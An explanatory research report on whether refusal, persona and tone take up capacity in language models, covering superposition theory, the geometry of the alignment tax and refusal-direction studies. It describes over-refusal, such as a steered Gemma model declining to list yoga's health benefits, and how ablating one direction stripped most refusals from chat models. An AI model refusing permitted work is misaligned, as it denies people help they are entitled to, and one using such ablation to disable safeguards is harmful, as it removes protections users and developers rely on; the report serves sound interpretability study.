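# Do trained safety behaviors take up representational capacity inside language models?

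## What it would mean for safety to take up capacity

Large language models are neural networks that predict the next piece of a text. Developers train them in two stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training, which covers all later training, turns the base model into a chat model, which follows instructions, declines requests that its developer considers harmful, and answers as a particular assistant in a particular manner. Post-training usually doesn't change the number of parameters. It is an open question whether the added behaviors take up room that the model could otherwise use for knowledge and skill, and most of the evidence comes from openly released models of 1 to 72 billion parameters.

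Models sometimes score lower on tests of reasoning or knowledge after safety training than before it, which might suggest that safety behaviors take up capacity. Yet refusal, the most studied of these behaviors, seems to depend on very little inside the network. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) traced it in a range of open chat models to one direction among the thousands available. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) complicates this finding by describing different directions for different kinds of refusal. Even so, a handful of directions seems unlikely to crowd out much else.

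Whether safety behaviors take up capacity affects how a developer can fix a drop in performance after safety training. If the training has displaced knowledge, the developer can restore it only by making the model larger or removing something else. Different training data, a gentler fine-tuning method, or a better way of scoring the answers may fix a drop that has another cause.

### Where a behavior could take up room

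Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps one vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, for each token. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds something to it. Within a layer, attention first brings in information from earlier tokens, turning the incoming vector x into y = x + Attn(x). A small feed-forward network, the MLP, then works on each token separately, and the layer passes on y + MLP(y).

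The numbers in the stream are activations, which change with every input. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers in the matrices that the layers use to read from and write to the stream. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every prompt. A behavior could therefore take up room both in the stream while the model runs and in the weights that store what the model has learned.

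Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel, hundreds of dimensions wide in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. What one layer writes stays there until another layer deletes it, so the dimensions work somewhat like memory or bandwidth. Elhage and colleagues expected this bandwidth to be in very high demand, because an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At that ratio, the neurons in the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to 1. This is a good reason, even before looking at any data, to take seriously the possibility that safety training takes up capacity, since whatever it adds to the stream goes into a crowded channel.

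Researchers describe the contents of the stream in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input or the planned output, such as a text being in French or a request being dangerous. The usual working assumption is that a model represents a feature as a direction, and that the further the vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the property is present. In their review of the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) find good support for the claim that some concepts work this way, but also counterexamples in some models to the claim that all of them do. Models also appear to hold more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition.

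Two interventions test what a direction r does. Steering adds it to the activations, replacing x with x + αr, where α sets the strength. Ablation removes it, replacing x with x − r(r·x) when r has length one, and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. If a model stops refusing after ablation, the direction was necessary for refusal on the prompts tested. If steering makes it refuse harmless requests, the direction was sufficient for refusal on those requests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that another feature might compensate for the missing one on different inputs, and that steering may bypass the computation that normally produces the feature.

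Three behaviors are at issue. Refusal means declining a request. Persona is the speaker the model presents, by default the developer's assistant, although a user can assign another role. Tone is the register of the text. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) separate persona from tone at the level of features in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google. Some features call up the Assistant and its traits, while others make the text more formal, childlike or gritty.

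Only refusal is a safety behavior in the narrow sense, but a persona can also prevent some harmful behavior. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) prompted their models with sample conversations in which the assistant was polite, helpful and accurate and never had to refuse anything. The models still often avoided harmful behavior.

### Four things that look like the same loss

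Capacity is the finite room a model has for features and facts, and researchers measure it in parameters, activation dimensions or bits. A capacity tax is capability lost because a safety behavior occupies room that other features would have used. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter and that they memorize until they are full. At that rate, a model with one million parameters holds about 450 kilobytes. If it were full and post-training made it memorize 45 kilobytes of stock refusals, it would have to lose a tenth of what it held. If it were half empty, the refusals would take up the same amount of room without displacing anything.

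The point at which a model is full is uncertain. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) also cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, which falls to 1 when each fact appears 100 times in training instead of 1,000.

Interference is capability lost because two features, or two updates to the weights, overlap. It can happen even when the model has unused capacity. For example, if a model's direction for dangerous chemicals is also used in ordinary chemistry, training that strengthens its reaction to dangerous chemicals will also change its answers to homework questions, no matter how many dimensions are unused.

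*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why features overlap. Marine biology and abstract algebra almost never come up in the same text, so a model can save space by keeping both in the same dimensions. The days of the week share dimensions because their arrangement encodes their order.

Overlap like that in the marine-biology example results from scarce room, which blurs the line between interference and a capacity tax. Young (2026) proposes a way to distinguish them in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* Let v be the safety direction, with length one, and let C be the subspace spanned by the capability directions. Young defines the tax rate as τ = ‖P_C v‖², the share of v's squared length that lies inside C. A developer can push the model along v without affecting any of those capabilities when τ = 0, but every such push affects them when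 τ = 1.

The rate then splits into two terms, τ = τ₀ + R(d), where d is the width of the stream. R(d) comes from packing unrelated features into too few dimensions, and it shrinks as the model gets wider unless the number of capabilities grows just as fast. τ₀ comes from the tasks themselves and does not shrink with width. Young's example is persuasive writing, which may draw on the same modelling of a reader's beliefs as manipulation does, in which case widening the model would not separate the two. This theory assumes linear directions and small changes to the model, and it has yet to be tested by measurement. It implies that a loss that fades in wider models probably came from limited capacity.

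A drop in benchmark scores can come from either of those causes or from neither. For example, if a script marks a quiz by exact match, a base model that answers "Paris" gets the point, but a chat model that gives the same answer in a friendly sentence does not. Askell and colleagues had a similar problem with Lambada, a test of predicting a passage's last word, where formatting details changed the scores much more than their alignment prompt did.

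Finally, a model may decline to use an ability it still has. For example, when a user asks how to kill a frozen Python process, the model might apologize and say it cannot help with violence. Researchers call this over-refusal. The weights still contain the model's knowledge of operating systems, and rewording the question will often get the answer.

Experiments can help distinguish these losses by testing what reverses them. A fairer scoring script corrects the quiz result. Ablating the refusal direction should restore an answer that refusal was suppressing. If the ability returns at once, safety training cannot have deleted it to make space, although the two features may still have interfered while the model ran. A failure to recover is harder to interpret because it could result from overwritten storage, interference in the weights, or a backup feature that keeps the refusal going.

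### Units for a footprint

Researchers have used at least five units to measure how much of a model's capacity a behavior takes up. One of these units requires a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent.

| Unit | What it counts | The whole it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
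| Dimensions | Independent directions in the stream that the behavior uses | The width of the stream |
| Variance | How much of the activations' spread across inputs a feature accounts for | The total spread |
| Latents | Dictionary entries that accompany or cause the behavior | The size of the dictionary |
| Weights | Parameters that the behavior depends on | All parameters of the model |
| Bits | The shortest set of instructions that produces the behavior, given the model | No fixed total |

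These measures can't be converted into one another at a fixed rate. A single refusal direction in a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide makes up about 0.02 percent of the dimensions. To stop a model from writing along such a direction r, Arditi and colleagues replace every matrix W that writes to the stream with W − r(rᵀW), which changes weights in every layer. But anyone who already has the model can reproduce the edit from the 4,096 numbers in r, which take up 8 kilobytes at 16 bits each.

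The share of variance a feature takes up can also misrepresent how much a network relies on it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two features of their input, one easy (the value of a single input) and one hard (whether the sum of four inputs is odd). The networks learned both perfectly. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) later reported in *Representation biases* that the easy feature accounted for over 50 percent of the variance in the layer just before the output, and the hard one for only around 5 percent. Features that a network learns earlier also tend to take up more variance. Safety behaviors come late in training, so if the same bias holds in large chat models, variance would understate how much those models rely on them.

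A count of latents depends heavily on the autoencoder used. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders trained on pretraining text generally lacked a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on chat text had one. Counts can also be far larger than the single-direction picture suggests. Ivanov and colleagues cite 2,538 latents for refusal in a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. By contrast, methods that look for the directions of greatest variance cannot find more directions than the stream has dimensions.

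These difficulties stem from a more general one, which Sharkey and colleagues also raise. Activations pass through a model's mechanisms, but the mechanisms are in the weights. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network that implements a specific function. A refusal circuit could share most of its parts with circuits that do other work. In that case, counting its parts would overstate how much capacity is used only for refusal.

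Measurements in bits need the most careful interpretation. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's complexity, given a model's weights, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score using those weights. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge in pretraining and that post-training merely surfaces it. On that view, a short program can draw on a large amount of existing knowledge. For example, refusing a dangerous request requires recognizing one, and a base model may already have learned to do so in order to predict text about danger. A small number of bits would then show that post-training added little, but not how much capacity the finished behavior uses.

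### The phrase "alignment tax"

Askell and colleagues stated the worry in the form that later writers repeat: alignment may impose a "tax" on performance, making aligned models weaker than raw ones. The first intervention they examined was a prompt of about 4,600 words. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so if it lowers performance, it cannot do so by displacing knowledge stored in them. The term therefore included, from early on, losses not caused by a shortage of parameters.

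Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, widened the term further in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) to cover any added expense, delay or loss of performance from aligning a system. Development taxes are the researcher time, computing and human feedback that alignment requires. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, his rough guess was 5 to 20 percent of GPT-3's development cost. Time-to-deployment taxes are the delay between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one. A performance tax is a drop in a model's score on some capability after alignment. It can be negative, since alignment training sometimes raises scores. Leike also counts refusals of legitimate requests as a performance tax, which standard benchmarks tend to miss.

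Only the performance tax is relevant here. In this report, "alignment tax" (or "safety tax") means any measured drop in capability after alignment or safety training, whatever its cause. A capacity tax is the part of that drop, if any, that occurs because safety behaviors take up representational capacity. Leike suggests measuring a performance tax by the extra computing an aligned model needs to get back to its old score. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 percent. This measure works for an ability that has become less reliable, but it works less well for a fact that is no longer in the weights, because a second attempt usually won't produce the fact either.

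## What one more feature costs in superposition

Superposition lets a model represent more features than it has dimensions. Without it, a stream 4,096 numbers wide could hold only 4,096 features, and once the stream was full, a new safety feature would have to replace an old one. With superposition, the new feature can overlap existing ones, but overlapping features interfere with one another. Most of what researchers know about this interference comes from small artificial networks in which they choose the features themselves and can work out the best arrangement.

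### Why a rare feature is cheap

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks to compress a list of features into a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. The input x has one number per feature. Each number is zero with a set probability and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list to h = Wx, and the network outputs ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and b is a list of constants called biases. Column W_i of W is the direction for feature i. Training reduces the squared error between output and input, with extra weight on the features the experimenters marked as important.

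With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network represented depended on how often they were active. When all five were always active, it represented only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each was zero 80 percent of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was zero 90 percent of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

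A formula for the loss helps explain this. In a network without the ReLU, the loss is roughly

Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j·W_i)²

where I_i is the importance of feature i. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The second is interference, which grows whenever two directions overlap. In this linear case, it never pays to represent more features than there are dimensions. The ReLU changes the balance. When only one feature is active, any negative overlap pushes the other outputs below zero, where the ReLU erases it, and a slightly negative bias erases small positive overlaps too. Most of the remaining damage occurs when overlapping features are active at the same time, which is unusual if both are rare.

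*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) compares the gain from representing one more feature with the interference it causes. The comparison starts with one feature per dimension and adds another that points the opposite way to an existing one. If every feature is active independently with probability p, the gain is of order p, while the interference is of order p², the chance that both members of the pair are active. For feature strengths spread evenly between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give a gain of (4/3)p − p² and interference of (4/3)p². At p = 1 percent, the gain is about 100 times the interference. The two are equal at p = 4/7, so features that are active more than about 57 percent of the time are not worth adding in this way.

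Now suppose the new feature is active on every input, while its neighbor is still active on 1 percent of them. The two then interfere whenever the neighbor is active, and the loss from interference rises to 0.0133. Representing the neighbor reduced the loss by only 0.0132, so the network would do slightly better to drop the neighbor and give the new feature the whole dimension.

Elhage and colleagues observed a gradual version of this. They took a pentagon of features, each active 5 percent of the time, and changed the frequency of one. The other four moved away from it as it became more frequent and toward it as it became rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, it disappeared, and the remaining four formed two opposite pairs.

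By this reasoning, a refusal feature should take up little capacity, because most requests are harmless and leave it inactive. A persona or a tone could take up more, because it is present in every reply. But Guo and colleagues also show that leaving a feature out adds only that feature's variance to the network's error. A signal that is always on at the same strength has no variance, so a bias can supply it without using any dimension. A persona should therefore take up activation space only to the extent that it varies, for example because users can assign other roles.

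How much a new feature interferes with others also depends on which features are active together. In experiments by Elhage and colleagues, features that always occurred together took directions at right angles when there was room, while features that never occurred together took opposite directions. If large models behave similarly, a refusal feature could share dimensions with a poetry feature with almost no interference. It would interfere more with a feature for dangerous chemistry, because the same prompts often activate both.

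### How features divide the dimensions

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of a feature as the fraction of a dimension that it takes up:

C_i = (W_i·W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)²

The sum includes all features, including i. If no other direction overlaps with W_i, the numerator and denominator are equal and C_i = 1. Each feature in an opposite pair of equal length has a capacity of 1/2, and each feature in the pentagon has 2/5. A feature that the network does not represent has W_i = 0, and its capacity counts as 0. The capacities of all features add up to at most the number of dimensions.

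Training then resembles dividing a fixed budget of capacity among features. At the best division, a little extra capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that has part of a dimension. A feature gets a full dimension if extra capacity would reduce the loss by more than this amount all the way up to a full dimension. It gets no capacity if even the first small share would reduce the loss by less.

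Scherlis and colleagues work out exactly how capacity is divided among features in a network that has to compute y = Σ v_i x_i² with fewer neurons than features, where v_i is the importance of feature i. The total capacity available determines a threshold λ. Features with v_i above λ get a full dimension, those with v_i below 2λ/(k − 1) get none, and those in between get a fraction of one. The term k is the kurtosis of the features, a statistic that is high when a feature is usually zero and occasionally large.

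If a feature is active with probability p and its values when active are spread evenly around zero, then k = 9/(5p). At p = 1 percent, k is 180, and a feature can fall almost 90 times below the threshold and still get a share of a dimension. At p = 60 percent, k is 3, and features active at least that often get either a full dimension or nothing.

This result gives an estimate of how much a safety feature would affect the other features. If it takes up a small capacity C, the others have C less between them, and the loss on them rises by about C times the common value of extra capacity. A small reduction affects only the features that have a partial share of a dimension, and the least important of these may no longer be represented at all. If safety training displaced anything in this way, it would probably displace rare knowledge of little general use, which an ordinary benchmark might not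 test.

These toy networks learn how to arrange their features from scratch, however. Safety training starts with a model whose features already have directions, and a short period of fine-tuning may not reach the best division of capacity among features. The loss could then be larger than the theory implies, or could affect different features.

### One hundred safety features in 4,096 dimensions

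The capacity formula allows a rough estimate for a stream 4,096 numbers wide. Suppose that it holds 65,536 features, 16 per dimension, and that their directions are random and of length one. Two random directions in d dimensions have a squared overlap of 1/d on average. With N features, each one's capacity is therefore about

C = 1 / (1 + (N − 1)/d) = 1 / (1 + 65,535/4,096) ≈ 0.059

A perfectly efficient packing would give each feature d/N = 0.0625 of a dimension, so random directions waste little. Adding 100 safety features, each with its own random direction, lowers every other feature's share by about 0.14 percent. The 100 safety features together take up about 6 of the 4,096 dimensions.

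This estimate treats all features as equally important and equally frequent. If safety features were important or constant enough to need whole dimensions at right angles to everything else, they would cost more:

| Added to the 65,536 features | Fall in every other feature's share |
|---|---|
| 1 feature with a dimension of its own | 0.02% |
| 100 features packed at random like the rest | 0.14% |
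| 100 features with a dimension each | 2.3% |

The figure of 65,536 is only an illustration. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) cites a count of about 12 million interpretable features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers who made that count thought it was probably orders of magnitude too low. When the total is larger, each additional feature has less effect. Adding 100 features to 10 million random ones in the same 4,096 dimensions would lower the existing features' share by about 0.001 percent.

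An average share also doesn't distinguish a rare feature from one that is always active. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study how wide a vector must be for a layer to read from it whether both features in each pair are active. If k of m features are active in a vector of width d, each reading has noise of order √(k/d). When few enough features are active, the required width is between 2 and 16 times k log m, depending on how the layer sets its thresholds and how the researchers count errors.

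Suppose 50 of the 65,536 features are active at once. Adding 100 rarely active features raises k log m by about 0.01 percent, because the total number of features appears only inside the logarithm. Adding one feature that is always active raises it by 2 percent. A constant signal would again be an exception, since it shifts each reading by the same amount every time and the thresholds can correct for that.

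Width also determines whether a new feature displaces another or only adds interference. Guo and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 equally frequent features, with 50 active on average. In narrow networks, some features had directions of normal length and others had almost none, although nothing distinguished the two groups beforehand. More features had a direction in wider networks, and all of them did at a critical width that grows as E log(n/E), where E is the average number of active features and n is the total. Below that width, a new feature may displace another, and any resulting loss of capability is a capacity tax. Above it, the new feature only adds to the interference.

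For 50 active features out of 65,536, E log(n/E) is about 360, and the theory multiplies this by a constant of order one to get the critical width. A width of 4,096 is probably well above that. Guo and colleagues also note that, above the critical width, the error falls in inverse proportion to width, and they cite earlier work that found this pattern in open language models. This suggests that such models have room for most of the features they use. But 50 is a guess at how many features are active at once in a large model, and uneven frequencies raise the critical width, with the rarest features getting a direction last. Language contains many rare features, so some of them may still not have enough room.

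None of these estimates includes the extra capacity needed to make a safety feature hard to attack. If the feature's direction overlaps slightly with many others, an attacker can change its activation by activating those other features. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to small, deliberately chosen changes in the input more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. If superposition causes much of the vulnerability of real models, making them robust would require them to represent fewer features, which would hurt their performance. Elhage and colleagues hesitate to say how far this applies in practice, because such attacks have other good explanations.

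### The alignment tax as an angle

Young starts from the safety behavior rather than the features it might displace, and asks how far training can push a model toward safety without changing any of its capabilities. The largest possible safety gain is B√(1 − τ), where the tax rate τ measures how much the safety direction overlaps with the capabilities, and B is a limit on how far training may move the activations. In practice, such a limit comes from the penalty that many training methods apply when a model's answers drift too far from those of the original.

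The part of τ that comes from packing averages m′/d, where m′ is the number of capabilities that have nothing to do with safety. The reason is simple: a random direction has, on average, 1/d of its squared length along any one dimension. With d = 4,096 and 100 unrelated capabilities,

τ ≈ 100/4,096 ≈ 0.024 and √(1 − τ) ≈ 0.988

Preserving all 100 capabilities exactly therefore means giving up about 1.2 percent of the safety gain, or about 0.6 percent at twice the width. The average of m′/d still holds here, but Young's formal bound doesn't apply because it requires the capability directions to be closer to perpendicular than 100 random ones are at this width.

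The 1.2 percent is the share of the safety gain forgone, so it isn't comparable with the 0.14 percent of capacity that the other features lost in the earlier example. It also depends heavily on how many capabilities someone decides to protect. With 1,000 unrelated capabilities, τ is about 0.24 and the forgone gain is 13 percent. If all 65,536 features counted as capabilities, their directions would fill the whole space, so τ would be 1 and no safety gain would be possible without affecting some capability.

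That extreme result has little bearing on real training, because nobody needs to keep every feature exactly as it was. The chance overlap with any one capability is 1/4,096, which would be difficult to detect on a benchmark. Practical methods protect only a few capabilities. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), for example, estimates its capability subspace from a small set of datasets for abilities such as reasoning, coding and truthfulness.

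There is a more serious problem with the tax rate: squaring the overlap removes its sign. Young writes that when τ = 1, "any safety gain requires capability loss". But the theory's own formula for the best available trade-off disagrees. With one capability at an angle α to the safety direction, the largest safety gain ΔS for a given capability change ΔC is

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

The tax rate is 1 both when the two directions are the same and when they are opposite. In the first case, α = 0 and ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together. In the second, ΔS = −ΔC, so every gain in safety lowers capability by the same amount.

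Partial overlaps have the same problem. If the cosine between safety and a capability is 0.3, a push of length one along the safety direction raises the capability by 0.3. If the cosine is −0.3, the same push lowers it by 0.3. The tax rate is 0.09 in both cases, because it measures only how strongly safety and the capability are linked. Young discusses a "negative tax", in which improving a capability also improves safety, but identifying one requires the signed cosine.

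The evidence for the theory is also weak so far. Young shows that it fits several earlier findings, but says these retrospective fits are not evidence because any theory with an adjustable amount of overlap would fit the same findings. In one of them, low-rank safety fine-tuning, which restricts the update to a few directions, changed capability test scores by less than 1 percent. The theory estimates that an update using 8 of 4,096 dimensions disturbs each capability by about 0.2 percent, but this is a share of squared length rather than a change in test scores, so the agreement between the two figures means little.

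Young proposes better tests but does not run them. A researcher could measure the overlap between safety and each task before safety training, then check whether the tasks with the largest overlaps lose the most performance. This test would have to account for the sign of the overlap, because a task with a large positive overlap should improve. Another test would compare models of different widths. As width d increases, the performance loss on arithmetic and translation should shrink as 1/d, while the loss on persuasive writing and chemistry should level off above zero.

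The theory also represents safety training as a single shift of the activations, averaged over all inputs. This may fit a persona or tone that affects every reply. It fits refusal less well, because a refusal feature can stay inactive on a homework question and not affect the answer, even if its direction overlaps with those used to produce the answer. In the toy networks, how often a feature is active accounts for most of the difference in how much capacity it takes up.

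### Computing a feature costs more than storing it

A direction in the residual stream only records that the model should refuse. The model also needs neurons and weights to compute when to refuse. For example, it may have to combine "the user wants instructions" with "the result would be dangerous", since neither alone is a good reason to refuse.

Networks can carry out some computations in superposition too. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Without superposition, this takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. When the features were rare enough, every neuron helped compute many of them, and the network produced useful approximations.

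*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a harder task, computing whether both features are active for every pair among m features. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair. In the paper's construction, each neuron responds when at least two features in a random subset are active. To check a pair, the network averages the neurons whose subsets contain both features. Because few features are active at once, false positives mostly average out.

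Hänni and colleagues show that a network can compute the AND of every pair of m features with roughly m^(2/3) neurons, even when the inputs are themselves in superposition. For 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs and m^(2/3) is 100, but the real requirement would be much larger because the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. They also show that a deep network of width d can imitate a circuit of width about d^1.5, provided that few of the circuit's features are active at a time. Their results cover only features that are either on or off.

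Adler and Shavit prove limits on how many features a layer can compute. Storing m′ features can take as few as order log m′ neurons, so the number of features a layer can store may grow exponentially with its width. But computing m′ new features, such as pairwise combinations, takes at least order √(m′ log m′) neurons and order m′ log m′ parameters, so a layer with n neurons can compute at most order n²/log n features. That is close to the number of weights in an n-by-n matrix, so a layer is likely to run out of parameters before it runs out of directions.

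Even so, each additional feature needs few parameters. Adler and Shavit give an explicit construction that uses order m′ log² m′ parameters for m′ features. If the unknown constant is 1, a model with 65,536 features needs roughly 300 parameters for each additional one, or 30,000 for 100 safety features. If the constant is 100, the total is 3 million, still less than 0.04 percent of a model with 8 billion parameters. But judging whether a request is harmful is much harder than combining two features that are already present, and a model without the necessary intermediate features would have to compute those too.

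Sharing weights also creates interference. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025), Olah, Turner and Conerly describe superposition in the weights as a central obstacle to explaining a model's circuits in general rather than only on single examples.

Safety training may not need to create many new features in a chat model. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random, untrained weights contains usable signals for all pairwise combinations of its inputs. If a base model represents danger and requests for instructions separately, one of its layers may already carry a signal for the two together. Safety training would then only have to connect that signal to refusal.

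## The refusal direction and the features behind it

If safety training mainly links a model's existing signals to refusal, that link may be narrow enough to find. Arditi and colleagues looked for it in 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Newer models have since replaced them, but later research on refusal still builds on this work.

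### One direction in 13 models

The researchers ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They recorded the residual stream at the tokens between the end of the request and the start of the answer. For each layer and each of these tokens, they subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

A model with 32 layers and five such tokens yields 160 candidate directions. To choose one, Arditi and colleagues tested them all on another 32 requests of each type. They kept the candidate whose ablation reduced refusal the most, provided that adding it caused refusals and that ablating it hardly changed the model's predictions on harmless requests. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might represent only the first word of a refusal. The chosen directions came from layers between a quarter and just over three quarters of the way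 through the models.

The researchers then ablated the chosen direction at every layer and every token while the models responded to 100 new harmful requests. In Llama 3 8B, the share of answers with a stock refusal phrase fell from 95 to 1 percent, and the share that a separate classifier judged safe fell from 97 to 15 percent. To test the opposite effect, they added r at a single layer while the models responded to 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse these too. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

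### Capability scores without the direction

If the refusal direction interfered with other features while a model ran, ablating it should raise the model's scores on ordinary tests. Arditi and colleagues ran six benchmarks on all 13 models with and without the direction. Averaging their results gives these changes, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Average change | Range across models |
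|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge of many subjects | −0.5 | −2.0 to +0.2 |
| ARC | School science | −0.3 | −1.1 to +0.7 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | −0.8 | −6.3 to +1.5 |
| WinoGrande | What a pronoun refers to | −0.3 | −1.3 to +0.7 |
| TinyHellaSwag | Choosing a sensible next sentence | 0.0 | −2.5 to +3.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | −3.2 | −5.9 to −1.0 |

Except on TruthfulQA, most of these changes are too small to distinguish from noise. The exceptions are Qwen 7B, which lost 2.0 points on MMLU and 6.3 on GSM8K, and Yi 34B, which lost 1.4 on MMLU and 1.3 on WinoGrande.

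Ablating the refusal direction lowered TruthfulQA scores in all 13 models. Many of the benchmark's questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. For example, when asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, Llama 3 8B normally corrects the premise, but with the direction ablated it offered reasons for a cover-up. The direction therefore seems to contribute to a useful ability, correcting false premises, as well as to refusal.

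No benchmark improved reliably, so the refusal direction was probably not noticeably suppressing any of these abilities. However, it may have had little opportunity to suppress them in these tests. The researchers used a public leaderboard's settings, which presented the questions without the usual chat format, so the models may seldom have been close to refusing.

The scores provide almost no evidence about whether refusal had displaced knowledge. Ablation empties one dimension, but it doesn't teach the model anything new to store there or restore any knowledge that training had overwritten. A better test would be to train the edited model and an unedited copy on the same new material, then check whether the edited one learned more. Because ablation empties only one dimension in 4,096, the difference would probably be too small to measure.

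The results are similar for predicting ordinary text. On a large sample of web text, ablation changed the models' average prediction error by at most 0.027, and the error fell in six models and rose in seven. Subtracting r at the single layer it came from, which also prevents refusal, raised the error in all 13 models, by 0.04 to 0.34. Ablation does less damage because activations on harmless text have only a small component along r to remove. This is consistent with refusal being a feature that is usually inactive, and superposition theory predicts that such features take up little capacity.

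### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for many reasons other than harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* tests whether these other refusals use the same direction, in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. It covers 11 sets of requests:

- Six concern safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes, and advice that only a professional should give.
- Two concern things a language model cannot do, such as transcribing a recording or describing its own childhood.
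- Two consist of incomplete or unanswerable requests.
- One comes from XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal.

The researchers computed a direction for each set from 32 requests that the model should decline and 32 that it should answer. In Gemma, pairs of these directions typically have a cosine of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. The directions for hate speech and crime are the closest, at 0.92, while those for XSTest and incomplete requests are almost at right angles, at −0.06. Sampling noise cannot explain these differences, because repeating the calculation with other requests of the same kind gave nearly the same direction, with a cosine of at least 0.95.

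The cosines are still only a rough guide. Ten of the 11 directions use the same pool of harmless requests, which makes them more alike. But subtracting averages picks up everything that differs between two groups of prompts, so differences in topic and wording between the sets make the directions less alike.

Despite these differences, steering along any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often Gemma refused. This agreement doesn't mean much, because at the highest strength Gemma refused almost everything. It declined at least 92 percent of the requests it should decline and at least 93 percent of those it should answer.

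Weaker steering is more informative. At a strength of 30, the crime direction made Gemma decline 98 percent of the requests it should decline and 66 percent of those it should answer. At the same strength, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person made it decline only 38 percent of the requests it should answer. At a strength of 60, this second direction produced 100 percent correct refusals and 66 percent mistaken ones, almost the same as the crime direction at 30. The two directions therefore give a similar trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals, but the second needs about twice the strength. Not every direction worked in every model. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests left both refusal rates at about 50 percent, where they had started.

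The directions also changed how the models refused. When a user asked how to steal money from an old lady, steering along the safety direction made the model reply that theft is illegal and immoral. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person made it reply that an AI cannot steal, and the one for incomplete requests made it reply that the question made no sense. The replies matched the directions most closely in Gemma. In Llama and Qwen, several of the non-safety directions mostly produced refusals on safety grounds.

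### Why one control can have many parts

Ablation gave a less uniform result than steering. In Gemma, ablating any one of the 11 directions stopped at most 14 percent of refusals. Directions computed from a mixture of requests stopped far more, up to 81 percent. The best of these stopped 97 percent of refusals on safety and policy grounds but only 41 percent of refusals of unclear or impossible requests. At least one other direction must contribute to the refusals that remained.

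Geometry may explain why steering and ablation give different results. Suppose one direction e triggers refusal, and a researcher has found a direction u whose cosine with e is c. Steering along u with strength α moves the activations along e by αc. If c is 0.5, doubling the strength makes up for the error. Ablating u removes only c² of a signal along e, or a quarter in this case. Many imprecise directions would then work for steering but fail for ablation, as in Gemma. The example of the two trade-offs also fits this explanation, since its directions have a cosine of 0.41 and one needed about twice the strength of the other.

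The mechanism behind refusal could therefore have more than one dimension even though a single direction controls refusal. A model could use many features to classify a request, combine the result in one direction, and refuse when the activations extend far enough along it. Ablating that direction would stop the refusals but leave the earlier features in place.

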